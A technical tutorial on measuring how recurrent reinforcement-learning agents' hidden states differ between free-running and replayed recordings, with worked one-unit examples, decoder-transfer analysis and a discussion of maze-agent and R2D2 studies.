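# Measuring hidden-state divergence between free-running and replayed recurrent agents

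## Two ways to record a recurrent agent, and why the recordings differ

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error to act for reward) use such networks when a single observation does not contain everything the agent needs. For example, if a robot passed a sign twenty steps ago and its camera no longer shows the sign, any trace of it must be in the hidden state. Researchers record hidden states and compare the recordings to learn what an agent has encoded or whether its internal activity has shifted.

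Researchers can record a recurrent agent while it acts on its own or while they feed it a sequence fixed in advance. The same network can produce quite different hidden states in the two cases. Some of the difference comes from faults in the recording, and some comes from the way the agent and its environment influence each other. A measurement of the difference is of little use until researchers can tell these two sources apart.

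### The loop between agent and environment

Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formal description of this setting, the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state that the agent never receives directly. At each step the agent receives an observation o_t, a lossy function of that state, and its policy selects an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. A recurrent agent condenses that history into its hidden state:

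h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t)

The policy then depends only on h_t. Training sets the weights of f, which stay fixed once training stops. Ideally, h_t is a sufficient statistic of the past, meaning that adding the full history would not improve a prediction of future reward.

Three recording conditions follow from where o_t comes from:

- **Free-running:** h_(t-1) → action → environment → o_t → h_t → action → environment, and so on round the loop.
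- **Self-replay:** observations from an earlier episode of the same agent, with the same weights → h_t → action, which has no effect.
- **Foreign replay:** observations from another agent, an earlier checkpoint, a human or a script → h_t → action, which has no effect.

Free-running recording is also called closed-loop or on-policy recording, and replay is also called open-loop. Both kinds of replay differ from experience replay, a training method that stores past experience and samples from it to update the weights.

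The maze experiments in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are a typical example of free-running recording. At each checkpoint, the experimenters froze a copy of the agent, let it act through 50 episodes with a shortcut open and 50 with it closed, and analysed the activity of the recurrent layer. Replay is less realistic, but it lets experimenters control the inputs. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) replayed the same recorded trajectories through three robot-control models. Because the inputs were identical, any difference in internal activity had to come from the models.

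### An agent with one unit

An example small enough to work by hand shows how much the choice can matter. Let the hidden state be a single number with the update

h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) + o_t

so that the agent keeps 80 per cent of its previous state and adds the new observation. In free running, let the agent's action push against its own state, and let the environment return that push plus noise:

o_t = -0.5 h_(t-1) + e_t

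where the e_t are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Substituting the second line into the first gives h_t = 0.3 h_(t-1) + e_t. Because e_t is independent of h_(t-1), the variances add: Var(h_t) = 0.09 Var(h_(t-1)) + 1. After some steps the variance settles at a value v that satisfies v = 0.09v + 1, so v = 1/0.91 = 1.099.

For foreign replay, let o_t be standard normal noise independent of the agent. Then h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) + o_t, and nothing cancels the 0.8 h_(t-1) term. The settled variance v satisfies v = 0.64v + 1, so v = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.778.

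With the same weights, the state variance is two and a half times as large under the foreign noise as in free running. Both sets of states average zero, so comparing their means would miss the difference. The foreign noise has a variance of 1, which is lower than the free-running observations' variance of 0.25 × 1.099 + 1 = 1.275. The state varies more under the foreign noise because, in free running, each observation is negatively correlated with the state just before it, which keeps the state small. The foreign sequence lacks that correlation.

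The most similar published agent is in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025), which studies a recurrent network that receives the position of a mass and outputs a force to steer it. Ger and Barak stack the environment's state and the network's hidden state into one vector, which a single matrix advances by one step. The eigenvalues of that joint matrix, not those of the network's own weight matrix, determine whether the system is stable. In the one-unit agent, the network's own factor is 0.8 and the joint factor is 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3.

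Feedback can also make the network's activity more variable. Ger and Barak found that early in training, their closed-loop network pushed the mass back towards its target in a way that made the joint system oscillate with growing amplitude. In the one-unit agent, replacing -0.5 with +0.1 gives a joint factor of 0.9 and a free-running variance of 5.26, well above the replay value. Which recording has the higher variance therefore depends on the agent and its environment. Ger and Barak's main comparison is between ways of training rather than ways of recording. They trained one network in the loop and an identical one to imitate a teacher network driven by white noise. The imitator's performance in the loop went through a sharp breakdown even as its error on its own training data fell.

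### Self-replay reproduces the hidden states

Replaying an agent's own observations from the same initial state reproduces its hidden states, so replay alone does not cause the larger variance. If the one-unit agent starts at h_0 = 0 and the first three noise values are 1.0, -0.5 and 0.2, then in free running it receives the observations 1.0, -1.0 and 0.3, and its hidden states are 1.0, -0.2 and 0.14. When the agent restarts from h_0 = 0 without the environment and receives the recorded observations again, the update gives the same three states, 1.0, 0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2 and -0.16 + 0.3 = 0.14.

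This holds for any recurrent agent with a fixed f. If h_(t-1) and o_t are the same in both runs, h_t is the same too. Since the runs share a starting state, their hidden states match at every step. A long self-replay of the one-unit agent therefore has variance 1.099, the same as the original episode. The recorded observations are still correlated with the agent's state, even though the agent no longer influences them.

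The first check on any recording pipeline is therefore self-replay, which means recording an episode, replaying it, and subtracting one set of states from the other. Engineers who train recurrent agents already use a version of this check. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, divides the probability of each recorded action under the current weights by its probability when the agent acted. Every ratio should be 1 before the first weight update, and ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) treats any other value as proof of a bug. For agents with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a type of recurrent cell), the program saves the LSTM state from before the episode data begins and recomputes all later states from it in order. Comparing the hidden states directly is a stricter test, because two different states can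 give the same action probabilities.

Zlotnikov and colleagues ran such a check at scale. They had two of their models, LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA, drive simulated robots, stored every camera frame without loss, and fed the frames back in. The replay reproduced the live action exactly on all 53,864 steps, across three collections of indoor scenes. For LightNav-0 they had to switch off the default JPEG compression, which would have altered the frames. The result shows that exact agreement is attainable in a large system. It does not test a recurrent state directly, because the check covered actions and the models are transformers that carry a history of past frames, not recurrent networks with a vector h_t.

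Even so, the two recordings are not guaranteed to match bit for bit. Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, and the order of operations affects the rounding. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, processing several inputs as a batch can give slightly different results from processing them one at a time, and a CPU and a GPU can give different results for identical inputs. A free-running agent usually computes one step at a time, while a replay program may process the whole sequence in one pass, so the order of operations often differs between the two.

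In *ScaleRLT*, Lu, Ni and Li (2026) measured the effect in a looped language model, which runs one block of layers several times per token (word fragment). They generated text, then recomputed each token's log-probability in an ordinary pass with the same weights. In 32-bit arithmetic on one type of GPU, the two log-probabilities differed by more than 0.00001 for about 1 per cent of tokens in 96-token texts and about 19 per cent in 4,096-token texts. In a coarser 16-bit format, the largest difference was 0.45 at 96 tokens and 1.6 at 4,096. The replay was exact in all 195 configurations they tried when it used the same batch composition, step schedule and GPU routines as the original run. These figures are for a language model's output probabilities, so researchers have to find the tolerance for an agent's hidden states separately.

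Rounding error stays small in the one-unit agent. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the replayed state is off by at most ε/(1 - 0.8) = 5ε, however long the episode. A network whose updates amplify small differences has no such bound.

### What breaks the identity

When self-replay fails by more than rounding error, the starting hidden state is a good first thing to check. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2022) lists the choice of hidden state at the beginning of each sequence among the details an implementation must get right. Zero is correct only if the agent started from zero. The maze agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) kept their hidden state from one attempt to the next, so a replay of the third attempt has to start from the hidden state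 at the end of the second.

Software can also get the starting state wrong without raising an error. SB3-Contrib, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, requires the user to pass the LSTM state and an episode-start marker at every prediction so that the hidden state updates correctly. In TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library built on PyTorch, a similar marker resets the hidden state at the start of each episode. PyTorch's *Recurrent state lifecycle* warns that if the marker is always false, the hidden state silently carries over from one episode to the next while the rewards still look plausible. According to the same document, when TorchRL processes a whole sequence at once, it returns a usable hidden state only at the end of each trajectory and fills the earlier slots with zeros. To record the hidden state at every step, a researcher would need to run the network step by step.

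If the weights change, f becomes a different function, so the same inputs no longer produce the same states. This happens routinely during training, because the algorithm stores hidden states and then updates the network that produced them. *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM*, a blog post by kandouss, compares training with and without periodic recalculation of the stored states. In both gridworld tasks tested, the policy drifted further during each update when the states were not recalculated. Recalculation barely improved performance in the task that needed little memory, but helped much more in the task where the agent had to find and revisit several goals. Each setting had only three trials, and kandouss measured the policy and the reward, not the distance between old and new hidden states.

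Random noise interferes with self-replay only if it enters the state update f. Randomly sampled actions don't interfere, because the recording already contains them and the observations that followed. Suppose, however, that the one-unit agent adds a random value with standard deviation 0.1 to its state at every step, and the replay draws fresh values. The gap between the two runs then settles at a variance of 2 × 0.01/0.36 = 0.056, a standard deviation of about 0.24, although every observation matches. *Retriever* (2026), a framework for robot manipulation, treats a stochastic policy as a deterministic one with an extra input of random bits, and also logs the seeds or the drawn values. In recurrent language models, each replay evaluates one realisation of the internal randomness, so averaging over that randomness takes many replays (*Recurrent Looped Transformer*, 2026).

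When the agent is replayed on a foreign sequence, it never produced those observations itself, so there are no original states for the replay to match. How much the states change has to be measured, and it varies from model to model. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict, from a model's internal state, which way an outside force had turned the robot. For LightNav-0, the accuracy in the three scene collections was 0.947, 0.906 and 0.868 on its own trajectories, and 0.938, 0.935 and 0.915 on another model's. OmTrackVLA's readout was wrong more often than right, and was closer to chance on the model's own trajectories (in the first collection, 0.408 on its own and 0.342 on another model's). The turns differed in number and timing between the two conditions, so small gaps in these figures mean little. In some navigation agents, however, fixed stimuli weaken the encoding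 of a variable.

### The previous action as an input

Many agents receive more than o_t. Their update is h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t, a_(t-1)), sometimes with the last reward as well, so a recording of only observations is incomplete. The study by Schlegel and colleagues shows why designers include the action and how leaving it out would affect a replay.

They compared several ways of feeding the previous action into a recurrent cell. In the additive design, the network multiplies the action by a set of weights and adds the result to the other inputs. In the multiplicative design, the action in effect selects which weight matrix the network applies to the observation and the old hidden state. The tasks included two versions of a T-shaped maze. The agent gets a cue at the start of a corridor and must turn the correct way at the end. In the original version, the agent moves by compass direction, and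 the cue means the same thing whatever the agent does in between. Cells with and without action input had similar median success in this version.

In the second version, Directional TMaze, the agent steps forward or turns on the spot, and its observation depends on the direction it faces. Networks without action input failed to learn the task, and additive networks failed to learn it within 300,000 steps. Multiplicative networks did best across 100 runs. Action input matters because, once the agent has left the first position, turning left or right in the corridor gives the same observation, an ordinary wall, so the two histories differ only in the action.

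A replay without actions merges those histories. How badly this distorts the hidden state depends on the architecture. Feeding zeros in place of the action removes one term from an additive update. In the multiplicative update as Schlegel and colleagues write it, the action multiplies everything else, so zeros remove both the observation and the old hidden state. With the usual tanh, the new state is then zero at every step. A wrong action, such as one shifted by a single time step, applies the wrong weight matrix.

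We can quantify the error with a variant of the one-unit agent whose observation is split into an action channel and a noise channel. Its update is h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) + a_(t-1) + e_t, with a_(t-1) = -0.5 h_(t-1), and its free-running variance is 1.099, as before. If a replay of the agent's own episode omits the action channel, the update becomes h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) + e_t, and the variance rises to 2.778. A foreign sequence of pure noise gives the same variance, so variance alone can't distinguish it from the faulty replay.

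The history dependence of h_t also limits what can serve as test data. A network without recurrence responds to an image the same way whatever came before it, so an experimenter can shuffle the images. Shuffled observations would put a recurrent agent into states that no episode could produce. Schlegel and colleagues therefore require "coherent trajectories the agent may potentially experience in the environment". They add that the policies that generate the data must cover the range of possible interactions, but these two requirements can conflict. An agent's own episodes are coherent but cover only the parts of the maze it visits. A scripted path can reach the rest, but it includes sequences the agent would rarely or never produce. Because the hidden state accumulates the past, even one unusual sequence can disrupt it, and it may not recover until the next reset.

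### Paired and distribution measures

Two kinds of measures quantify the difference between recordings. A paired measure matches states one to one, usually by time step, and compares the states in each pair, for example by the distance between h_t in the first run and h_t in the second. A distribution measure compares the two sets of states as a whole, for example by their variances, without pairing individual states.

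| Recordings to compare | Paired measure | Distribution measure |
|---|---|---|
| Free-running episode and its self-replay | Valid; should be zero up to rounding | Valid, but the clouds coincide |
| Free-running episode and a replay of it with an altered start, input channel or noise | Valid | Valid |
| Free-running episodes and foreign replay | Not valid | Valid |
| Two checkpoints or agents on one foreign sequence | Valid only if their hidden units correspond | Valid only if their hidden units correspond |
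| Two free-running episodes with different random seeds | Not valid | Valid |

Pairing requires the same input sequence, because otherwise step 40 in one recording and step 40 in the other are different situations. For two free-running episodes of the one-unit agent with different seeds, the mean squared distance between states at the same step is 1.099 + 1.099 = 2.198, even though the agent is the same. Between a free-running episode and an unrelated foreign replay, it is 1.099 + 2.778 = 3.877, but more than half of that would be there without any shift. Matching by position in the maze instead of by time helps only in part, since two visits to the same spot can follow different histories.

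The condition on hidden units matters when the weights differ. After a few training updates, each unit still plays roughly the same role, so the distance between hidden states from before and after the updates is meaningful. But two networks trained from different random initial weights may encode the same information in entirely different units, so the raw distance between their hidden states doesn't measure how much the encoded information differs.

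Distribution measures do not require a matched sequence, but they need enough data, and successive hidden states are not independent samples. In the one-unit agent, the correlation between neighbouring states is 0.3 in free running and 0.8 in foreign replay. For estimating an average, 1,000 successive states are therefore equivalent to about 540 independent ones in free running and about 110 in foreign replay. Two finite samples from an unchanged agent will always differ somewhat. The null baseline is the value a measure takes between free-running episodes that differ only in seed, and a real shift has to exceed it.

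## Navigation agents on prescribed paths: when replay weakens an encoding

In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk recorded maze agents both running freely and following a path copied from one agent. They wanted to know whether the hidden state carries more information about the agent's route as training proceeds. Free-running recordings alone cannot show this, because training also changes where the agent goes and what it observes. The copied path holds the observations fixed, but Liu and Borisyuk noticed that this can weaken the encodings under study.

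### The shortcut maze

The maze is a square with a corridor along its top edge. An invisible target lies in the top right corner, at the end of the corridor. A long wall separates the corridor from the area below, where every episode starts. The agent can walk around to the corridor's entrance or, in some episodes, take a shortcut through the wall. In the other episodes, a pink panel closes the shortcut. All other walls are white, so opening the shortcut also removes the maze's main landmark.

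At each step the agent receives 36 numbers, which give the distance and colour of the wall along 12 sight lines. It can turn left or right, move forward or stay still, and it earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the target within 200 steps. One of the network's 64-unit layers is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose activity is the hidden state. The weights are trained with PPO.

Each agent trains with a fixed probability p that the shortcut is open. Liu and Borisyuk ran the 50 open and 50 closed test episodes from the same 50 starting positions at each of 36 checkpoints, which were closer together early in training. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took the open shortcut about half the time, and agents with p ≥ 0.3 took it nearly every time.

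### Measuring how far two sets of states lie apart

To measure how strongly the hidden state reflects the route, Liu and Borisyuk took hidden states from time steps when the agent was still below the corridor and grouped them by how it later entered. The pre-shortcut set comes from episodes in which the agent used the shortcut, and the pre-entrance set comes from episodes in which it took the long way round. Many positions in the maze occur in both sets, so the sets would largely overlap if the hidden state encoded only position.

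The separation score is a normalised Wasserstein distance, which is a distribution measure. It pairs the states of the two sets so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Every state in the smaller set gets one partner, and the surplus states in the larger set get none. If u_i and v_j are hidden states from the two sets and N is the number of pairs, the score is

W = (smallest possible sum of |u_i - v_j| over the N pairs) / (N × D)

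where D is the largest distance between any two states in the recording. W is therefore the average distance between partners as a fraction of D, and multiplying every state by the same constant does not change it.

Suppose the states are single numbers, with 1, 2 and 3 in one set and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Every full pairing gives a total distance of 9, and D is 5, so W = 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. If the first set contains only its middle state, 2, and D stays at 5, the nearest partner is 4 and W falls to 2/5 = 0.4, even though no state's value has changed.

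This dependence on set size matters here because the agent's behaviour determines the sizes. An agent that always reaches the target and takes the shortcut in 10 of the 50 open episodes contributes 10 episodes to the pre-shortcut set and 90 to the pre-entrance set. Once it takes the shortcut in all 50 open episodes, each set gets 50. Taking the shortcut more often can therefore raise W even if the way the network encodes the route doesn't change.

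In free running, the score rose steadily over training and increased with shortcut use. Liu and Borisyuk read this as a sign that the hidden state encodes the route the agent intends to take. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the sets could move apart just because the agent sees different things. A half-trained agent takes both routes while the shortcut is open, so both sets contain views without the pink panel. A fully trained agent takes the long way only when the shortcut is closed, so the panel appears in only one set.

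Two results from free running count against this. The agents with p = 0.8 levelled off at about 90 per cent shortcut use after about 2 million steps, but their separation score kept rising. The score also remained linked to shortcut use when Liu and Borisyuk used only episodes with the shortcut open, in which the panel never appears.

Other recurrent agents have shown similar changes under a settled policy. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, measured how much information the hidden state carries about the belief, the probability of each environment state given the agent's past observations and actions. In a T-shaped maze with irrelevant variables added, the hidden state kept gaining information about the relevant part of the belief long after the agent had reached the optimal policy.

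### Imposing one agent's actions on all the others

For a stricter test, Liu and Borisyuk used what they call prescribed trajectories. They took the actions of one agent that used the shortcut about 60 per cent of the time, and recorded every agent's hidden states under those actions. The maze is deterministic once an episode begins, so the same start and actions give the same observations. This is foreign replay for every agent except the one that supplied the actions. The network does not take the previous action as an input, so they did not have to choose between feeding it the imposed action and the one the agent would have chosen.

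The separation score, computed for open-shortcut episodes only, still rose with training, but the differences between agents trained with different values of p shrank or disappeared. Liu and Borisyuk concluded that a better policy accounts for part of the increase seen in free running and a better encoding for the rest. Results from the prescribed path support this conclusion more firmly than the free-running checks do, because the path fixes both the views and the number of states in each set.

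However, the imposed path also changes what the score measures. In free running, a state belongs to the pre-shortcut set because the agent later took the shortcut, whereas on a prescribed path it belongs there because another agent did. The agent whose states are recorded might have turned the other way if its actions had controlled its movement. A rising score on that path shows that training makes the network better at distinguishing the observations along the two routes, but it is not direct evidence of the agent's own intention.

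The same problem affects any variable whose value depends on the agent's later behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read the network's activity) to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The correct answers are known only after the episode ends, so Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes that the agent played itself and tested them on another 1,000. In a foreign replay, the answers would describe another player's moves, so a good encoding of the agent's own plan could score poorly.

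Imposed paths also allow a comparison between trained and untrained agents, a use that does not depend on intentions. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sensed only their own movement to navigate simulated houses. A decoder could recover a rough floor plan from the trained agent's hidden state. To check whether an LSTM would hold such a map even without training, they moved an agent with random weights along the trained agent's path and fitted a decoder to its states as well. The overlap between the predicted and true floor plans averaged 32.5 per cent for the trained agent and 12.5 per cent for the untrained one.

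The gap must come from the weights, but only the trained agent was recorded on a path it had chosen. Moving a second trained agent along the same path would show how much of the 32.5 per cent depends on the agent having chosen its own path.

### Replay as a control and as a source of loss

Liu and Borisyuk conclude that fixed stimuli let researchers rule out changes in behaviour as the explanation for apparent changes in the network. They also conclude that fixed stimuli can weaken encodings and "could lead to some encodings being missed entirely". Because training shapes an agent's encodings and its policy together, they recommend also analysing the encodings under the agent's own policy. They compare this with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations and whose firing also depends on the task.

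The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than for the first. Liu and Borisyuk mention noticing the weakening but did not test it separately. The separation scores from the two modes are also hard to compare because they come from different paths, different numbers of states and possibly different values of D.

Liu and Borisyuk also did not measure how far an agent's hidden states in replay lie from its hidden states in free running. W compares two sets of states within one recording. If replay moved every state by the same amount in the same direction, both sets would move together and W would not change. A low score on the prescribed path could mean that the hidden states no longer differ between routes, or that they differ less relative to their overall spread.

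The shape of a path can also affect decoding, whether or not the agent chose the path. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded their agents' past positions from the hidden state, the errors were larger for excursions, which are stretches of path that roughly form a loop. A prescribed path with many loops would therefore give worse decoding even if replay itself had no effect.

### How an encoding weakens when the weights stay the same

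The one-unit agent shows how replay can weaken an encoding without changing the network. The encoded variable is the current observation o_t, which a linear decoder estimates by multiplying h_t by a slope. The best slope is Cov(h_t, o_t)/Var(h_t). With this slope, the decoder recovers a fraction R² = Cov(h_t, o_t)²/(Var(h_t) × Var(o_t)) of the variance of o_t.

In free running, h_t = 0.3 h_(t-1) + e_t and o_t = -0.5 h_(t-1) + e_t. The shared noise term contributes 1 to their covariance and the h_(t-1) terms contribute -0.15 × 1.099, for a total of 0.835. With variances of 1.099 for the state and 1.275 for the observation, the slope is 0.835/1.099 = 0.76 and R² is 0.835²/(1.099 × 1.275) = 0.50.

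In foreign replay, h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) + o_t, where o_t is independent of the old state. The state has variance 2.778, the observation has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. A linear decoder that predicts the observation from the state therefore has a slope and an R² of 1/2.778 = 0.36. The share of the observation's variance that it can recover has fallen from 0.50 to 0.36.

Foreign replay weakens the encoding because more of the old state carries over relative to the new observation, and a decoder has to separate the two. The carried-over part has a variance of 0.70 in free running, where the observation's variance is 1.275, and 1.78 in foreign replay, where the observation's variance is 1. Amplifying the foreign noise doesn't help, because the state grows in proportion and R² stays at 0.36.

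The effect is different for the previous observation. A decoder that reads o_(t-1) from h_t relies on what survives one further update. The state retains 30 per cent of its previous value in free running, once the agent's own feedback is included, and 80 per cent in foreign replay. R² is therefore 0.3² × 0.50 = 0.045 in free running and 0.8² × 0.36 = 0.23 in replay. The same replay that weakens the encoding of the current observation raises R² for the previous one about fivefold. Liu and Borisyuk warn about what can happen, so researchers need to check for it separately in each variable they decode.

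### Lost information and a code that has moved

So far, each decoder was scored on the recording to which it was fitted. Researchers can also fit a decoder in free running and apply it unchanged to the replay. For the one-unit agent, this means multiplying replayed states by 0.76. The variance of the error is 1 - 2 × 0.76 × 1 + 0.76² × 2.778 = 1.084. This exceeds the observation's variance of 1, so R² is 1 - 1.084 = -0.08. A negative R² means the decoder does worse than always guessing the average. When the replayed state is 2, for example, the transferred decoder estimates an observation of 1.52, while the best linear estimate is 0.72.

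Most of the encoding survives replay, since the refitted decoder still scores 0.36. The fall from 0.50 to 0.36 reflects information that no linear decoder can recover from the replayed state. The remaining information now corresponds to different values of the state, so the transferred decoder uses the wrong slope and its score falls further, to -0.08. That score alone would suggest that the encoding had vanished.

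In the opposite direction, a decoder fitted on the replay, with a slope of 0.36, scores 0.36 in free running, compared with 0.50 for a decoder fitted on free running. Its slope is too shallow, which lowers the score less than a slope that is too steep. Researchers who test only one direction may therefore overstate or understate how much the code has changed.

A hidden state can also shift a long way without any loss of encoding. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 0.5 to every observation in the foreign replay. The average state then rises by 0.5/(1 - 0.8) = 2.5, or one and a half standard deviations, and any distance between the two clouds would be large. A decoder refitted with a new intercept still scores 0.36, because the state varies with the observation exactly as before. The decoder fitted to the unshifted replay, which has no intercept, overestimates the observation by 0.4 on average and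 scores 0.20. In contrast, the clouds from free running and the original foreign replay have the same average, although the replayed state encodes o_t more weakly.

Scoring both decoders on the replay distinguishes most of these cases:

| Decoder fitted in free running | Decoder refitted on replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The encoding has survived and the code is much the same |
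| Low | High | The information is present, but the code has moved |
| Low | Low | The information is lost, or this type of decoder cannot read it |
| High | Low | The refitted decoder had too little data |

The last row follows from the definition of fitting. With enough data, no decoder of the same type can have a lower error than the refitted one on its own recording, by the error measure used to fit it. In practice, replayed episodes may be few and successive states are correlated, so a refitted decoder can easily overfit its training episodes. Test data should come from whole episodes not used for fitting.

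Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, also measures how much information remains. For normally distributed variables such as those of the one-unit agent, it equals -½ log₂(1 - R²), where R² is that of the best linear decoder. The hidden state therefore provides 0.50 bits about the observation in free running and 0.32 bits in foreign replay. Any smooth, reversible recoding of the hidden state leaves mutual information unchanged, so it can detect a loss of information but not a change in how the hidden state encodes it.

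The measured information also depends on which states the agent visits. In the T-shaped maze of Lambrechts and colleagues, the optimal policy visits 102 states of the environment equally often, so the hidden state can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits about them. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits or so. On a path that visited only 51 of those states equally often, the maximum would be 5.67 bits, so even a perfect encoding would seem to have lost one bit.

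### Decoder transfer in published agents

The clearest published example of a moved code in a recurrent agent comes from a change of maze, with the agent choosing its own actions throughout. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that combines an LSTM with a separate slot memory to navigate a series of corridors. Each corridor opens with a new cue that replaces the previous one and tells the agent which way to turn at the end. They trained the agent on corridors of 2 to 10 steps, then fitted linear classifiers to the LSTM state at the end of 20-step corridors and applied them unchanged to 50-step corridors.

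They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two cues, for which chance is 0.5. These are the averages over three trained networks:

| Cue read from the LSTM state at length 50 | Classifier fitted at length 20 | Classifier refitted at length 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Current cue | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Previous cue | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In longer corridors, the refitted classifier recovers the previous cue almost perfectly, so the transferred classifier's poor accuracy reflects a change in how the agent encodes the cue rather than forgetting. This result does not depend on a link between consecutive cues. Shchendrigin and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each value of the current cue and could still decode the previous one with an accuracy of 0.99, compared with 0.48 when they shuffled the labels.

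The figures don't show what kind of change took place. Shchendrigin and colleagues froze the classifier and the averages and scales used to standardise the states. If the average state drifts as the corridor gets longer, all the states may end up on one side of the classifier's boundary, which would reduce balanced accuracy to 0.5. A change in the direction that separates the two cues could have the same effect. Re-centring the states before applying the old classifier would distinguish these two explanations, and it is also worth doing when comparing free running with replay.

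The choice of episodes can also change how strong an encoding appears. In a harder maze, where markers along the corridor can reverse the meaning of the cue, Shchendrigin and colleagues decoded the required turn from the LSTM state with an accuracy of 0.70 over all episodes. With the same LSTM weights, the accuracy was 0.87 when they fitted and tested the classifiers on successful episodes only. Decoding accuracy could therefore differ between a replay set made up of another agent's successes and a free-running set, even if replay itself had no effect.

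A weaker transfer test stays within a single episode. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) recorded GRU agents searching a large simulated landscape for food and water. They fitted decoders of the agents' past and future positions on the first 75 per cent of each episode and tested them on the last 25 per cent. The agents explore widely at first and later return to places they have found, so behaviour can differ between the fitting and test periods. If a decoder fails, one would need to refit it on part of the last quarter to tell whether the agent has lost the position information or now encodes it differently.

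There is also some older evidence that information is actually lost. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) froze the features from which a trained network computes its actions and fitted decoders to them for several prediction tasks. The decoders did worse when fitted and tested on data from the initial, random policy than on data from the trained one. Because they were refitted, a change in how the features encode the information is an unlikely explanation. However, random play also leads to different scenes, and some of the tasks may have been harder there.

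None of these experiments trains a decoder on a recurrent agent's free-running states and then tests it on the same agent during replay. Liu and Borisyuk's maze would suit such a test because position has the same meaning in both modes. A classifier fitted on free-running states could predict whether the agent is below the shortcut or near the entrance. Comparing its score on the prescribed path with that of a classifier refitted on that path would show whether the weakening they noticed is a loss of information or a change in how it is encoded.

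The answer would also matter for the agent's behaviour. Like the transferred decoder, the part of the network that turns the hidden state into actions was trained in free running and is applied to replayed states without refitting. This may be why, in the experiments of Shchendrigin and colleagues, the code for the previous cue shifted while the code for the current cue hardly did: the agent needs the current cue to choose its turn, but the previous cue no longer affects any decision.

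## Replay from the wrong starting state: distance over time in R2D2 and in maze agents

A decoder measures what a replayed hidden state still encodes, but not how far that state is from the original. This distance is easiest to interpret when the replay has the right inputs and only its starting state is wrong. Self-replay from the correct starting state would reproduce the original states, so the whole gap is due to the wrong starting state. How the gap changes over time shows how long the starting state keeps affecting the hidden state.

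Many training programs cut long episodes into short sequences and start replay in the middle of an episode, where the stored hidden state is either missing or out of date.

### The distance at each time step

Let h_t be the original hidden state at step t and h'_t the replayed state at the same step. The per-timestep distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

d_t = |h_t - h'_t|

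This is a paired measure, so both runs must receive the same inputs. For an LSTM, h_t should include the cell's internal memory as well as its output, because both carry over to the next step.

The distance d_t depends on the scale of the network's activity, so researchers can divide it by D to compare agents. D is the root-mean-square distance between two free-running states at the same step of episodes that differ only in rollout seed. In the one-unit agent, the mean squared distance is 2.198, so D is 1.48. A normalised distance of 0 means the replayed and original states are identical, and a distance of 1 means they are as far apart as two unrelated free-running states typically are.

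Suppose the one-unit agent replays the second half of an episode from a starting state of zero. The original state at that point has a standard deviation of 1.05, so the typical initial gap is 1.05, or 0.71 after normalisation. At each step, both runs multiply their state by 0.8 and add the same observation. The observation cancels in the difference between the runs, so the gap shrinks to 80 per cent of its previous size. The normalised distance is 0.076 after 10 steps and 0.008 after 20.

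The initial value is below 1 because zero lies at the centre of the free-running states, but a distance below 1 doesn't show that a state is typical. If a larger network has a hidden state of 64 independent units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all free-running states lie at a distance of 6 to 10 from zero. A zero start again has a normalised distance of 0.71, but the agent never comes near zero in free running.

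After the first step, the curve of d_t can take one of three shapes:

- **It decays towards zero.** The network forgets its starting state, and the replay becomes reliable after a certain number of steps.
- **It levels off above zero.** Some difference persists. The weights may have changed since the recording, noise may enter the state update, or the network may have several stable states and have settled into the wrong one.
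- **It grows.** The network amplifies small differences. In most networks the activity is bounded, so the curve eventually flattens, often near a normalised distance of 1.

A plateau can also be a sign of good memory. Suppose an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor, and a replay begins halfway along from a zero hidden state. The replayed observations don't contain the cue, so if the agent remembers it perfectly, the gap between the free-running and replayed states will last all the way to the junction.

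### Starting states in R2D2

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this problem in detail in their 2019 agent, R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN). *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* reports that R2D2 was the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games. R2D2 learns by experience replay, so each weight update runs the current network over a sequence that an earlier version recorded. The network outputs a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action.

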